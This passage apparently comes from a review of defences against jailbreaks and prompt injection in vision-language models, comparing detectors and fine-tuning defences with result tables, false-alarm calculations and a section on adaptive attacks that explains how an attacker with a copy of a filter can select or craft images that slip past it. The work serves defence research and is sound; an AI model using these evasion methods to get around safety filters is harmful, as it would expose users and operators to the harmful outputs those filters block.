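| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
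| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | not tested | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Weng and colleagues describe AdaShield's effect on usefulness as minimal to positive, which is true of five models, but LLaVA-1.5's score fell by half. Other groups measured smaller drops for LLaVA-1.5 on the same test. Wei and colleagues found that its score fell from 32.1 to 27.3 out of 100, and Zou and colleagues found that it fell from 30.5 to 27.2. The wording of the added instruction may matter as much as the model.

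Weng and colleagues name response time as a third measure but publish no figures for it. The defences' designs suggest large differences in response time. VLGuard's fine-tuning took under two hours per model on two graphics cards and adds nothing to response time afterwards. AdaShield adds only some text to the input, while CIDER runs 350 rounds of noise removal on each image. JailGuard needs several complete answers to one question. In a later reproduction with eight answers (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026, *SALLIE*), a typical input took 12.9 seconds.

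### A detector that reads hidden states

Azov and colleagues' own defence, SALLIE, checks an input before the model writes anything. It looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the input to override those of the developer. The detector works as follows:

1. It runs the input through the VLM once and records the activations at the last position in each layer.
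2. In each layer, it finds the stored examples with the most similar activations, from a collection of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs.
3. It calculates what share of these neighbours are malicious, averages the shares over a range of layers, and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold.

The researchers tuned SALLIE, a detector that reads a VLM's activations, separately for Gemma 3 4B, Phi-3.5-vision and SmolVLM2 2.2B, then tested it on attacks from held-out sources. On Phi-3.5, it caught all 646 image-based attacks. On Gemma 3, it missed 24% of the image-based jailbreaks and all 140 prompt injections from the Astra set, though it caught about 99% of those from another set. On SmolVLM2, it missed every image-based jailbreak. Whether SALLIE detects an unseen attack therefore depends on which VLM it monitors.

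To find out which settings carry over, Azov and colleagues compared three ways of setting up the detector. The first uses the same settings for every VLM, the second adjusts only the threshold, and the third adjusts everything. They also added Gemma 4 E2B, which they had not used to choose the shared settings. The table gives F1 scores for pictures, where

F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + attacks missed)

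| VLM | Same settings | Threshold adjusted | Everything adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |

A new threshold was enough to make the detector work well on Gemma 4 and Phi-3.5, but no adjustment made it work well on SmolVLM2. Azov and colleagues suggest that safety training may affect how clearly a model's activations separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. They can't confirm this, because the models also differ in size, design and data.

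Low false-alarm rates carried over badly from one dataset to another. The researchers chose thresholds that gave at most 0.1% false alarms on their tuning data, but the fully adjusted Phi-3.5 detector flagged 11% of the harmless test pictures. If a service received 100,000 pictures, 100 of them attacks, that detector would flag about 11,000 harmless pictures along with the 100 attacks. With only the threshold adjusted, it raised no false alarms on roughly 500 harmless test pictures, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, or 600 false alarms in the same service.

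Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a detector on ordinary harmless and harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. It learns what activations normally look like for harmless inputs and flags inputs whose activations deviate. On LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, it ranked attacked inputs above harmless ones at least 99.97% of the time for each of five attacks.

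By the same measure, on which guessing would score 50%, an earlier detector, HiddenDetect, averaged 87% on LLaVA, 68% on Qwen2.5-VL and 94% on CogVLM. But a detector that ranks inputs well can still miss attacks once a threshold is set. In Azov and colleagues' test, HiddenDetect missed every pictured jailbreak when the threshold was chosen to avoid false alarms. A detector can also score well by recognising the format of the attacks, so near-perfect rankings like Liang and colleagues' need checking against harmless inputs in the same format, such as pictures of innocent text.

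### Attacks designed against the defence

An attack that is new to a detector may still predate it, in which case it wasn't designed to evade that detector. A defence tested only on such attacks will look stronger than it is. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 known attack images. Its miss rate is 1%, but an attacker with a copy of the filter can test all the images in private and send only the ten that pass, which makes the miss rate on the images sent 100%. If none had passed, the attacker could make new images and choose ones that both get past the filter and produce harmful answers.

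These tests are called adaptive because the attacker adapts the attack to the defence. They matter most for open models, because an attacker may be able to download the defence along with the weights.

VLGuard's perfect scores on LLaVA come from a non-adaptive test. Weng and colleagues computed most of the pixel attacks for LLaVA on MiniGPT-4 models, so the zero attack success rates show only that these images didn't transfer. An adaptive test would compute new images on the fine-tuned LLaVA itself, and Schaeffer and colleagues' success with direct attacks is a reason to expect more of them to succeed.

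Wei and colleagues tested their defence against a white-box adaptive attack designed to take it into account, and they report that the attack's success rate stayed low. This is better evidence than results on older attacks, but it depends on how hard the attackers tried, and here the attackers had also invented the defence. A stronger adaptive attack may still succeed, so tests by other groups would be better evidence than a second test by the inventors.

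### Refitting a defence to another model

Saying that a defence works on several models can mean that the method works after researchers fit it to each model, or that the values they fitted on one model work unchanged on others. Nearly all the evidence above is for the first.

| Defence | Stays the same | Fitted to each VLM |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | training examples | the model's weights |
| Wei and colleagues' subtraction | procedure and threshold of 0.2 | direction d in every layer |
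| SALLIE, threshold adjusted | number of neighbours and range of layers | stored activations and threshold |

Wei and colleagues' method carried over well in this first sense. On pictures that combine a scene with harmful words, it lowered the attack success rate from 81.4% to 11.7% on LLaVA-1.5, from 73.1% to 5.1% on ShareGPT4V and from 73.1% to 5.7% on InternVL-Chat 19B. Zou and colleagues' earlier version, which subtracts along the direction from harmful to harmless, was less consistent in the same test. It lowered the rate to 16.6% on ShareGPT4V, but only to 45.7% and 42.5% on the other two models.

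Within one model, a direction can also work on data it was not fitted to. Wei and colleagues computed d from 50 refused and 50 answered requests in one dataset, and it reduced the success of several kinds of attack outside that dataset. It worked less well on LLaVA-1.5 when the harmful part of the request was only in the picture, and 35.3% of such attempts in one dataset still succeeded.

The direction itself can't simply be reused in another VLM. Gemma 3 4B's activations have 2,560 numbers per position, Phi-3.5-vision's have 3,072 and SmolVLM2's have 2,048, so a direction from one doesn't fit the others. Equal length wouldn't be enough either, because directions from unrelated models matched little in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Directions from fine-tuned copies of one model were much more alike, so a business that has fine-tuned a public VLM might be able to reuse values fitted on the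 original, though it would still have to test them.

Fitting Wei and colleagues' method to a larger model may also be difficult because it needs 50 harmful requests that the model answers. If a well-trained model answers 2% of them, finding 50 takes about 2,500 requests, and those 50 may not be typical of the attacks that matter. Wei and colleagues haven't tested the method on models above 19B parameters. It also requires access to activations, so only the developer could apply it to a closed model.

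Azov and colleagues suggest getting around this by using a small open VLM to screen inputs before they reach a closed model, but they haven't tested the idea. The values fitted on the small model would then be used only on that model. But the small VLM would have to detect attacks that only the larger model can fully interpret, and SALLIE missed every image-based jailbreak in the test when it used SmolVLM2 to read the inputs.
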